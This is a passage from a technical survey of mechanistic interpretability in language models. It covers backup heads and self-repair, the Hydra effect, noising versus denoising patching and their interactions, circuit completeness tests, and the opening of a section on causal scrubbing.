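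Mueller's explanation for such omissions is that dependence is not transitive: C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder creates the danger and also prompts the escape, so its two effects cancel. (This differs from overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the result.)

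When B depends on A and C depends on B, C is certain to depend on A if A can bring about every possible value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Mueller takes these conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and expects both to fail in most neural networks, because many other units also influence B and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. The whole residual stream lies on every path, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

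The argument shows that dependence may fail to carry over, but not how often this happens. The S-inhibition heads meet neither condition, yet they change GPT-2 Small's answer through the name movers. The number features in Pythia-70M may not be a case of cancellation either. Many features could contribute to the same behavior, each with a real effect on the output that was too small for the first search to keep the feature. An experimenter could distinguish cancellation from small individual effects by ablating the number features together and checking whether the model still continues the list.

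Searching for the causes of every intermediate unit would find the missing units, but it would also return too many others, because nearly everything in a network influences something else. Mueller's second search also returned features for numbers inside a particular citation format, probably because the prompts contained many such citations. Output-based scores can include too much too. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studied transformers that find formulas to fit data, found that direct logit attribution gave larger circuits than patching did, with no clear cutoff for what to include.

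Mueller advises choosing which units to look for based on the purpose. Editing or shrinking a model may require only the units that change its output, but predicting its behaviour on new inputs also requires at least some of the units behind them. For prediction, Mueller recommends searching on varied text and testing the result on data that differ from it in controlled ways, which should remove features such as the one for citations.

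## Heads that take over when other heads are removed

In the indirect object task, three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than the heads' role would suggest. They searched for direct effects again in the damaged model and found other heads writing the answer. They chose the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class and named them backup name movers.

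Before the removal, four of these heads behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". After the removal, the negative name movers lowered the right name's score less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. The model therefore made up for the loss partly by raising the right name's score more and partly by suppressing it less.

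Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the removal. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before the third, 10.0, so their outputs are identical with and without the name movers. They could rise in the second search only because stronger heads were gone or because later parts of the model processed their outputs differently.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and tested whether the backups preserve the answer. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps to preserve the answer. This extra loss is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups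 had added, probably because other units adjusted too.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour when they removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was completing factual statements. To remove a layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token before and after. In their examples, removing one attention layer sharply increased the direct effect of a later one and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs that had been lowering the preferred token's logit also lowered it less after the removal.

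Across all 1,209 prompts, compensation was most consistent when layer 23 of 32 was removed, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance. At the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of the response when the removed layer was early, and MLPs supplied more when it was late.

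Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, which would reward a model for working with parts missing. But backups also appear in the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network even without dropout, which would reward the model in the same way, but they did not test this.

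### Measuring the repair of a single head

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed one head at a time from several models as they processed general text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the model's own training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined

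$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

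This measure covers only the loss of a direct effect, and a head that acts entirely through other heads has none. If removing such a head lowers the logit by 2, its self-repair is −2, which Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether models compensate for the loss of heads such as the S-inhibition heads.

Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it, although only the final normalization comes after them because that layer's attention and MLP run in parallel.

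### Repair by the final normalization

As with the entropy neurons, removing a head can change the scale that divides the final state. Let *z* be the original logit, and let *S* and *S′* be the scale before and after the removal. If no other unit responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a new logit of (*S*/*S′*)(*z* + ΔDE). Subtracting *z* and ΔDE gives

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(z+\Delta\text{DE}).$$

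Suppose the logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, so removing the head leaves 9.5 before any self-repair. If *S*/*S′* is 1.02, self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, which restores 38% of the loss. If the scale falls by 5%, the new logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10 and the repair is complete. If the scale falls further, removing the head raises the logit, even though its direct effect was helpful.

Other units often push the final state in the same direction as a head that strongly promotes a token, so removing that head shortens the final state and the scale tends to fall. Rushing and Nanda's example is head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose as a clear case. On the head's top 2% of tokens, the scale fell 91% of the time when they replaced its output with its output on other text, 99% of the time when they replaced it with its average output, and every time when they replaced it with zero.

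This kind of repair does not replace the lost information. A smaller divisor enlarges every difference between logits, so if the remaining units give the wrong token the highest logit, the model assigns that token an even higher probability.

To estimate how much the normalization contributes, Rushing and Nanda divided its part of the self-repair on each token by the head's direct effect on that token, limited the result to between 0% and 100%, and averaged. In many layers the average was around 30%. Their summary describes this as a share of self-repair, but the calculation gives a share of the direct effect. The limits turn every negative value into zero, so values that varied randomly around zero would still have a positive average, but without the limits a few extreme values dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

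How much normalization contributes to the compensation also depends on the intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) replaced neurons' activations with values from matched prompts, a change that doesn't necessarily shorten the final state. They estimate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

### Erasure neurons

Self-repair can also occur when a later neuron partly cancels a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons and the loss of their subtraction anti-erasure.

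Researchers removed head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where the last MLP compensated most for its removal. The neuron that contributed most to this repair usually had a negative direct effect before the removal and a less negative one afterwards. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The helpful neurons vary with the text, though. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the last layer's neurons also changed slightly, some in each direction, and most of these changes cancelled out.

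Self-repair of the same head also varies widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original direct effect. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M has sizeable direct effects, but they show no clear relation to how the logit changes when the head is removed. An average of 70% repair could therefore be far from the repair on most individual tokens.

### A switch or a standing response

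The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating units instead respond all the time, in proportion to the signal they receive. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The team moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation (*λ* = 1), through a midpoint with no information about truth (*λ* = 0), to their activation on the opposite statement (*λ* = −1). At each step they measured a later unit's contribution *E* to the right verdict. A switch would keep *E* constant and then make it jump. They expected a straight line,

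$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope *γ* for a unit that compensates. For one late neuron in Gemma-2-9B, *a* was −0.33 and *γ* was −0.73 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 after the swap. This neuron opposes the verdict in normal use, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens.

The team tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 the slope was negative. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted two steps in between fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model, and slightly curved lines predicted them better. The evidence favours a smooth response over a sudden switch, but it comes from one task and from units the team chose because their weights favour or suppress words about truth.

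They also tested GPT-2 Small by changing name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 followed a line, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, by a factor of seven. Of the six original backups in those layers, four followed a line and two had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

A negative slope means that a unit's contribution rises as the other signal falls. An erasure neuron's contribution might rise from −1 to 0 and a backup's from 0 to +1, so the slope alone can't distinguish them. Ahmad and colleagues show that compensation need not involve a special reaction to damage, but telling the two apart still requires checking what the unit writes in the intact model.

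### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these kinds of repair separately in the indirect object task. They removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in support from other units, 0.32 from weaker opposition by heads like the negative name movers, and 0.14 from the normalization.

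They then compared six Pythia models after removing enough heads in each to lower the direct contribution by 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, which left its logit difference slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally lowered the logit difference by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could recover more by reducing that suppression. The extra support from other heads was also much weaker in the larger models.

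Experiments on small models may therefore exaggerate how well large ones compensate, at least in this task. Factors other than size also matter, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recovered about 70% of the loss in its middle layers on factual statements.

### Two mistaken inferences

A unit can matter even if removing it does not change the output. Concluding that it does not matter requires the output to stay the same on every relevant prompt, not just on average. It also requires assuming that removing anything that contributes to an output would change that output. This assumption fails in two situations that Mueller takes from the philosophy of causation.

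In overdetermination, several causes act together, and each would have been enough alone. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, even though her rock was a cause of its breaking.

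Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar units in these models usually add up. Mueller writes that removing units one at a time would find the active cause and miss only the backup. That is true when the backup is imperfect, as it usually is in language models, but a perfect backup would hide both itself and the active cause, as in the small network with a backup.

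Complete erasure is different because the erased head makes no net difference to the logit, even in the intact model. In this case, ablation correctly measures the head's net effect on the logit, and the head's direct effect is misleading.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit matters in the intact model because it matters once others are gone. Gong and colleagues provide good evidence that some heads, the backups, do matter once the name movers are gone. They ranked heads in GPT-2 Small by how much more damage each one's removal did when the name movers were also missing. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they instead used 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, the average score was 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically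 to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

If removing a unit alone has no effect, it does not follow that the unit is irrelevant, because its effect may depend on whether other units are present. A backup unit may contribute only when the main unit is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in the intact model, with the same activity, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed alone.

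The backup heads in GPT-2 Small already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and this grew to 1.68 afterward. Only the first figure is evidence that they matter in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads also copy names in more general text, so they are backups only for this task.

### Completeness and minimality

Because single removals can mislead, Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by removing heads in combination. They kept the normal activity of only some heads, replaced the activity of the others with averages, and measured the average logit difference. The whole model's average was 3.56. The circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of that, but a circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1. Matching the intact model's output therefore gives no reason to include the backups.

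Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, each of which can do the task, and an explanation includes only one. If *K* is that circuit, nothing remains of the explanation, but the model still works, so the score is high.

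The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and every score was small. They then used a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and found a set with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from different classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the team could not explain why they were so damaging. The circuit is therefore incomplete, though the failures do not show what is missing.

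Gong and colleagues tried to fill the gap for one choice of *K*, the three name movers. In their version of the test, the circuit without backups scored 0.47 and Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.30. Adding the eight heads Gong and colleagues ranked highest instead reduced the score to 0.24. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it to 0.18, even though that method was worse at identifying the known backups. So a low score for one *K* is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads. Gong and colleagues also used their ranking to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The selected heads did better than random ones in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

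Minimality tests whether every head in the circuit belongs there. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit for which

$$\bigl|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\bigr|$$

is large. In other words, the head must make a difference after the experimenter has removed a suitable set of others. Every head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The table gives four examples.

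| Head tested | Heads already removed | Logit difference before removing the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9, S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0, backup | Name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Head 9.6 passes even though removing it improves the result, because the criterion counts changes in either direction. Head 9.0 barely passes, and only in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability to do the task. Since the experimenter can choose *K* to suit each head, some heads outside the circuit might also reach 1%. Passing shows that a head can affect the output of some damaged version of the circuit, which is much weaker than showing that the intact model relies on it.

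## Why two forms of patching rank the same heads differently

In the two invented networks, noising and denoising gave opposite results for unit A. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in real models and traced it to the interaction between a unit and the rest of the network.

### Interaction from four runs

Measuring the interaction of one unit takes four outputs: *Y* in the clean run, *Y* in the corrupted run, *Y* in the clean run with the unit's corrupted activity (noised), and *Y* in the corrupted run with the unit's clean activity (denoised). Write *N* for the fall in output caused by noising and *D* for the rise caused by denoising:

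$$N = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}, \qquad D = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The interaction *I* is the difference between them:

$$I = N - D = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The effect measured by noising therefore equals the effect measured by denoising plus the interaction. Both methods switch the unit between its clean and corrupted values, but noising does this while the rest of the network is clean, and denoising does it while the rest is corrupted. A positive interaction means the unit contributes more to the behaviour when the rest of the network is clean.

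In the invented network with a backup, the interaction of unit A is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. Adding this to the unit's denoising effect of 4 gives a noising effect of 0. In the network that needs two active units, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4, and adding it to the denoising effect of 0 gives a noising effect of 4.

This identity is plain algebra and doesn't make either measurement the correct one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because denoising keeps every route around the unit at its corrupted value. They describe the noising effect as the pure effect plus an extra term, but one could equally describe the denoising effect as the noising effect minus that term. The term "natural indirect effect" is also confusing because it has been used for both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in 2001 for what denoising measures, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues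 follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and use it for what noising measures.

### When the interaction vanishes

The residual stream that a unit writes to also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other outputs the bypass. Later layers receive only the sum of the unit's output and the bypass. If the effects of the unit and the bypass on the model's output simply add, changing the unit has the same effect whatever the bypass contains, so the interaction between them is zero. The interaction is also zero if switching prompts leaves either the unit or the bypass unchanged.

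Suppose the stream is a single number that equals 0 in the corrupted run, and switching to the clean prompt makes the unit add 1 and the bypass add 2. If the output is three times the stream, noising and denoising both give the unit an effect of 3. If the output is the square of the stream, denoising gives 1² − 0² = 1 and noising gives 3² − 2² = 5, so the interaction is their difference, 4.

For any smooth function, the interaction depends on the two changes and on how curved the function is. Write *δ_M* for the change in the unit's output, *δ_B* for the change in the bypass, and Ψ(*z*) for the final output as a function of the stream *z*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

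$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |I| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\bigl\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\bigr\|,$$

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over all the states between the four runs. In the example, the second derivative of the square is 2, and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the two prompts were further apart and both changes doubled, the interaction would rise to 16.

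The inequality sets only an upper limit, so distant prompts do not guarantee a large interaction. To see how the interaction changes with distance, the team gradually moved the patched activity of six heads in GPT-2 Small from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew in size roughly in proportion to the distance, becoming more negative for name mover 9.9 and more positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

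### Agreement across tasks and models

In GPT-2 Small, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising correlated at 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only switches one word between singular and plural. The correlation was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on year ranges. On indirect objects, it was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated ones. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for year ranges in GPT-2 XL.

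The lowest figures may exaggerate the problem. A rank correlation over all heads weights the order of two heads with almost no effect as much as the order of two important ones, and GPT-2 XL has far more heads than GPT-2 Small. The comparison between tasks is also imprecise, since the tasks differ in more than the distance between prompts. The two versions of the indirect object task are a better test because they use the same clean prompts.

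Prompts that make the two forms of patching agree closely can also hide the effects of some heads. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in noising's top 26, not even head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. A name still repeats after the swap, so these heads probably carry much the same signal in both runs. The interaction is then small partly because the prompts hide the heads' effects.

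Researchers often test search methods on models whose correct circuits they already know. Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, produces such models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction of every unit in 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a public collection. In 99 of the programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every unit and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a unit changed the output.

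Tracr builds models that store each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with another one that also differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. A search method can therefore do well on most of these models without handling the interactions that make noising and denoising give different results in a trained model.

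### What each ranking misses

The most detailed results come from running GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, where the corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for some of the 26 heads in the circuit. The ranks in parentheses run from the most helpful of the model's 144 heads to the most harmful.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
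|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
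| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because little else in that run supplies the right name. Corrupting the same head in a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because other heads still supply the name and the model compensates for the loss. Noising head 9.6 improves the result, so a search that kept the heads with the highest noising scores would discard one of the three heads that copy the answer. Noising also moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128.

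Denoising misses the heads at the start of the circuit. Noising places all nine of the model's duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in its top 26, while denoising places only head 5.5 in its top 26. Denoising gives eight of the nine scores within 0.02 of zero and the ninth, head 0.1, a score of −0.142. These heads detect and use a repeated name, but the corrupted prompt has none. Restoring a previous token head there marks the word after "John", but the mark is useful only if a second "John" follows, and none does.

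The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Together the two lists include 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three all lower the right name's score relative to the wrong name's, so ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would move them up.

For 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect varied so much across prompt pairs that its standard deviation was larger than its average. A head's average rank may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on a particular sentence.

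Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use disagreements between noising and denoising to classify connections. They treat a connection that only noising finds as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising finds as part of an OR gate, and one that both find as additive. To check these labels on the indirect object task, they deleted one or two connections into the same unit. For AND gates, deleting two did about as much damage as deleting one. For OR gates, deleting one did little damage. For additive connections, deleting two did much more damage than deleting one. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while those into an AND gate typically came from heads with different roles.

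They also built circuits by combining both methods and compared them with noising circuits that had the same number of connections. Removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 Small did more damage, which suggests that they included more of the alternative routes. When run alone, the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well. But the labels depend on where the search stops. If one method keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections will appear on only one list and be mislabeled as parts of a gate. The team made the two lists equally long to limit this, but equal length doesn't guarantee that the two cutoffs were equally strict.

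### Interactions between groups

Interactions also arise between units that an experimenter noises together. For two heads or groups A and B, the cross-interaction is the cost of noising both minus the two separate costs:

$$X(A,B) = N(A \text{ and } B) - N(A) - N(B).$$

The cross-interaction between A and B equals the change in the effect of noising A when B is already noised. In a larger set, every combination of two or more units has its own interaction term, so a set of ten heads has 1,013 of them.

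The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to the single-unit interaction because the single-unit formula subtracts the effect in corrupted surroundings from the effect in clean ones, and the formula for pairs does the reverse. In the invented network that needs both A and D, noising either one or both has an effect of 4, so the cross-interaction is −4, while the interaction of A was +4. For A and its backup C, noising either one alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 4, so the cross-interaction is +4, while the interaction of A was −4.

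In GPT-2 Small, noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but noising only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Noising only the circuit caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the behaviour a set of heads accounts for, because by that measure the circuit would account for 129% of what all the heads do.

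The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this result. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they normally help, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted. In that state, they push the model toward the wrong name. The difference between these effects is the cross-interaction, −2.52. The 1.44 is also the gap between the whole model and the circuit running alone, a standard measure of how well the circuit explains the model. Wang and colleagues had reported a gap of only 0.46, using averages as replacements.

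Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured pairs of heads and found negative cross-interactions in all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. The strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5: corrupting head 8.6 reduces the effect of noising head 5.5 from 1.08 to 0.58. This would be expected if much of head 5.5's effect passes through head 8.6, as the backward tracing of the circuit had suggested.

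A positive cross-interaction can mean that two heads are redundant, or that the harm one head does depends on the other. The cross-interaction was positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. When the team corrupted head 8.6, the harm done by head 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62. The negative name movers probably rely on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention to the right name. This relationship fits neither the AND gates nor the OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain the gap between noising and denoising.

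The results for the backup name movers were more surprising. If a head takes over when the name movers fail, noising it should cost more once they are corrupted. For three of the eight backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the cost changed by at most 0.02. All three are among the four that most resemble name movers. The clearest responses came from other heads:

| Backup head | Cost of noising it, name movers intact | Cost with name movers corrupted |
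|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Head 11.2 switches from hurting the answer to supporting it. These figures are compatible with the rise Gong and colleagues measured in the backups' combined direct contribution. That rise is a total for all eight heads, so a few of them could account for most of it, and Gong and colleagues measured it after setting the name movers to zero instead of giving them corrupted values.

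Gong and colleagues also show how to avoid measuring every combination of heads when the main ones are already known. Removing a whole group of heads changes another head's effect by the sum of that head's interactions with the group, including those that involve several members at once. Testing the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small against the three name movers took 283 forward passes, while measuring only the pairwise interactions would have taken 567.

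In the year-range task, ablating the whole layer 1 MLP lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating the whole layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects and suggests that the functions of the two MLPs overlap. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* had described most of the early MLPs as a chain, in which each relies on those before it, but had not tested them in combination.

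### Reporting the interaction

Removing the interaction from the noising scores leaves the denoising scores, which miss the early heads of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result. A large interaction is a sign that a unit's score depends on the choice of prompts, or that testing units one at a time will miss part of the mechanism. A researcher who has already done the noising needs only one more run per unit to measure it, because all units share the clean and corrupted runs.

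They compare the problem to one in epidemiology. In a study of stomach infections, alcohol appeared to raise the risk in younger people and lower it in older ones. An average over both groups would have hidden this reversal, and adjusting for age would have treated it as a nuisance, even though it was the most interesting finding.

However, a unit's interaction does not identify the units it interacts with. Corrupting the name movers barely changes head 10.10's effect, so the head's interaction of −0.368 must come from somewhere else, even though it looks like redundancy with them. It could come from anything that dampens a name the model already favours, including the negative name movers and the final normalization.

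A single signed number for a pair of heads can also hide two opposite relationships. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the indirect object circuit. For each pair, they recorded the strongest synergy (the heads achieve more together than separately) and the strongest redundancy across the 256 possible states of the other eight heads. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so they can cooperate in some states and duplicate each other in others. Induction head 5.5 paired with S-inhibition heads scored 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, which fits a chain. Paired with duplicate token head 3.0, it scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, which fits two routes for the same signal. Each score is the most extreme of 256 values, so it shows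 that a relationship can occur but not that it is typical.

Some interactions appear only among three or more inputs. Aghilar and colleagues analyse an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, so each input matters, but only in combination with both of the others. They prove that some standard pair scores are zero here, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as misleading values of ±1/4.

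The indirect object circuit is also an unusually favourable case. Its heads have fairly distinct roles, which researchers had already established by ablating whole groups, so it was possible to check whether the interactions matched those roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when many units each contribute a little to several functions, the interaction between two of them mixes several relationships and becomes hard to interpret. Searching over combinations of units is still necessary, and they suggest using interactions to narrow the search. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and current models have far more.

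## Causal scrubbing on induction heads and a bracket checker

Models have too many combinations of units to test one by one, so causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation in a single experiment. The method, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, keeps only the information that the model uses according to the explanation. It randomizes everything else together, including any weak units that the explanation omits, and measures how much worse the model performs.

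### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, with arrows from each unit to the units that use its output. Researchers may redraw this graph, for example by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as the new graph gives the same result on every input. The second is a smaller interpretation graph, whose nodes stand for quantities a person can understand. The third is a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model's graph. Any part of the model without a match is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

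Redwood Research's example is a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two checks. The third number is irrelevant, and so is unit C, which also feeds into D. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes". The algorithm works backward from the output:

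1. D should represent "yes", so the algorithm picks a random input with that answer, such as (1, 9, 2).
2. In (1, 9, 2), the first number fails its check and the second passes. For A, the algorithm picks an input whose first number also fails, such as (2, 5, 8). For B, it picks one whose second number also passes, such as (7, 4, 1).
3. A should depend only on the first number, so it receives the 2 from its input and takes the other two numbers from an unrelated input. B receives the 4 and two unrelated numbers.
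4. C runs on an unrelated input.
5. D combines these values of A, B and C, and the experimenter compares the result with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "yes", although no part of the network has processed the reference input.

Irrelevant units that feed into the same unit all take their values from one random input, while those that feed into different units take theirs from different inputs. A unit that feeds into two others can also send a different value to each, as in path patching. *A comparison of causal scrubbing*, which also covers two similar methods, notes that this allows causal scrubbing to mix more inputs than patching the original network could. The computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

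### The share of loss recovered

Averaging over many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss. Researchers then place it on a scale between a baseline and the intact model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

The usual baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. Redwood Research warns that the percentage of loss recovered can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

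A vague hypothesis can also easily get a high score. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. A score therefore means little unless you know how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to randomize.

### Induction in a two-layer model

The first published case is a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, and head 0.0 is a previous token head. After "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", the induction heads should predict "ley". In the standard account, their queries come only from the current "urs", their keys only from what head 0.0 copied from the earlier "urs", and their values only from the earlier "ley".

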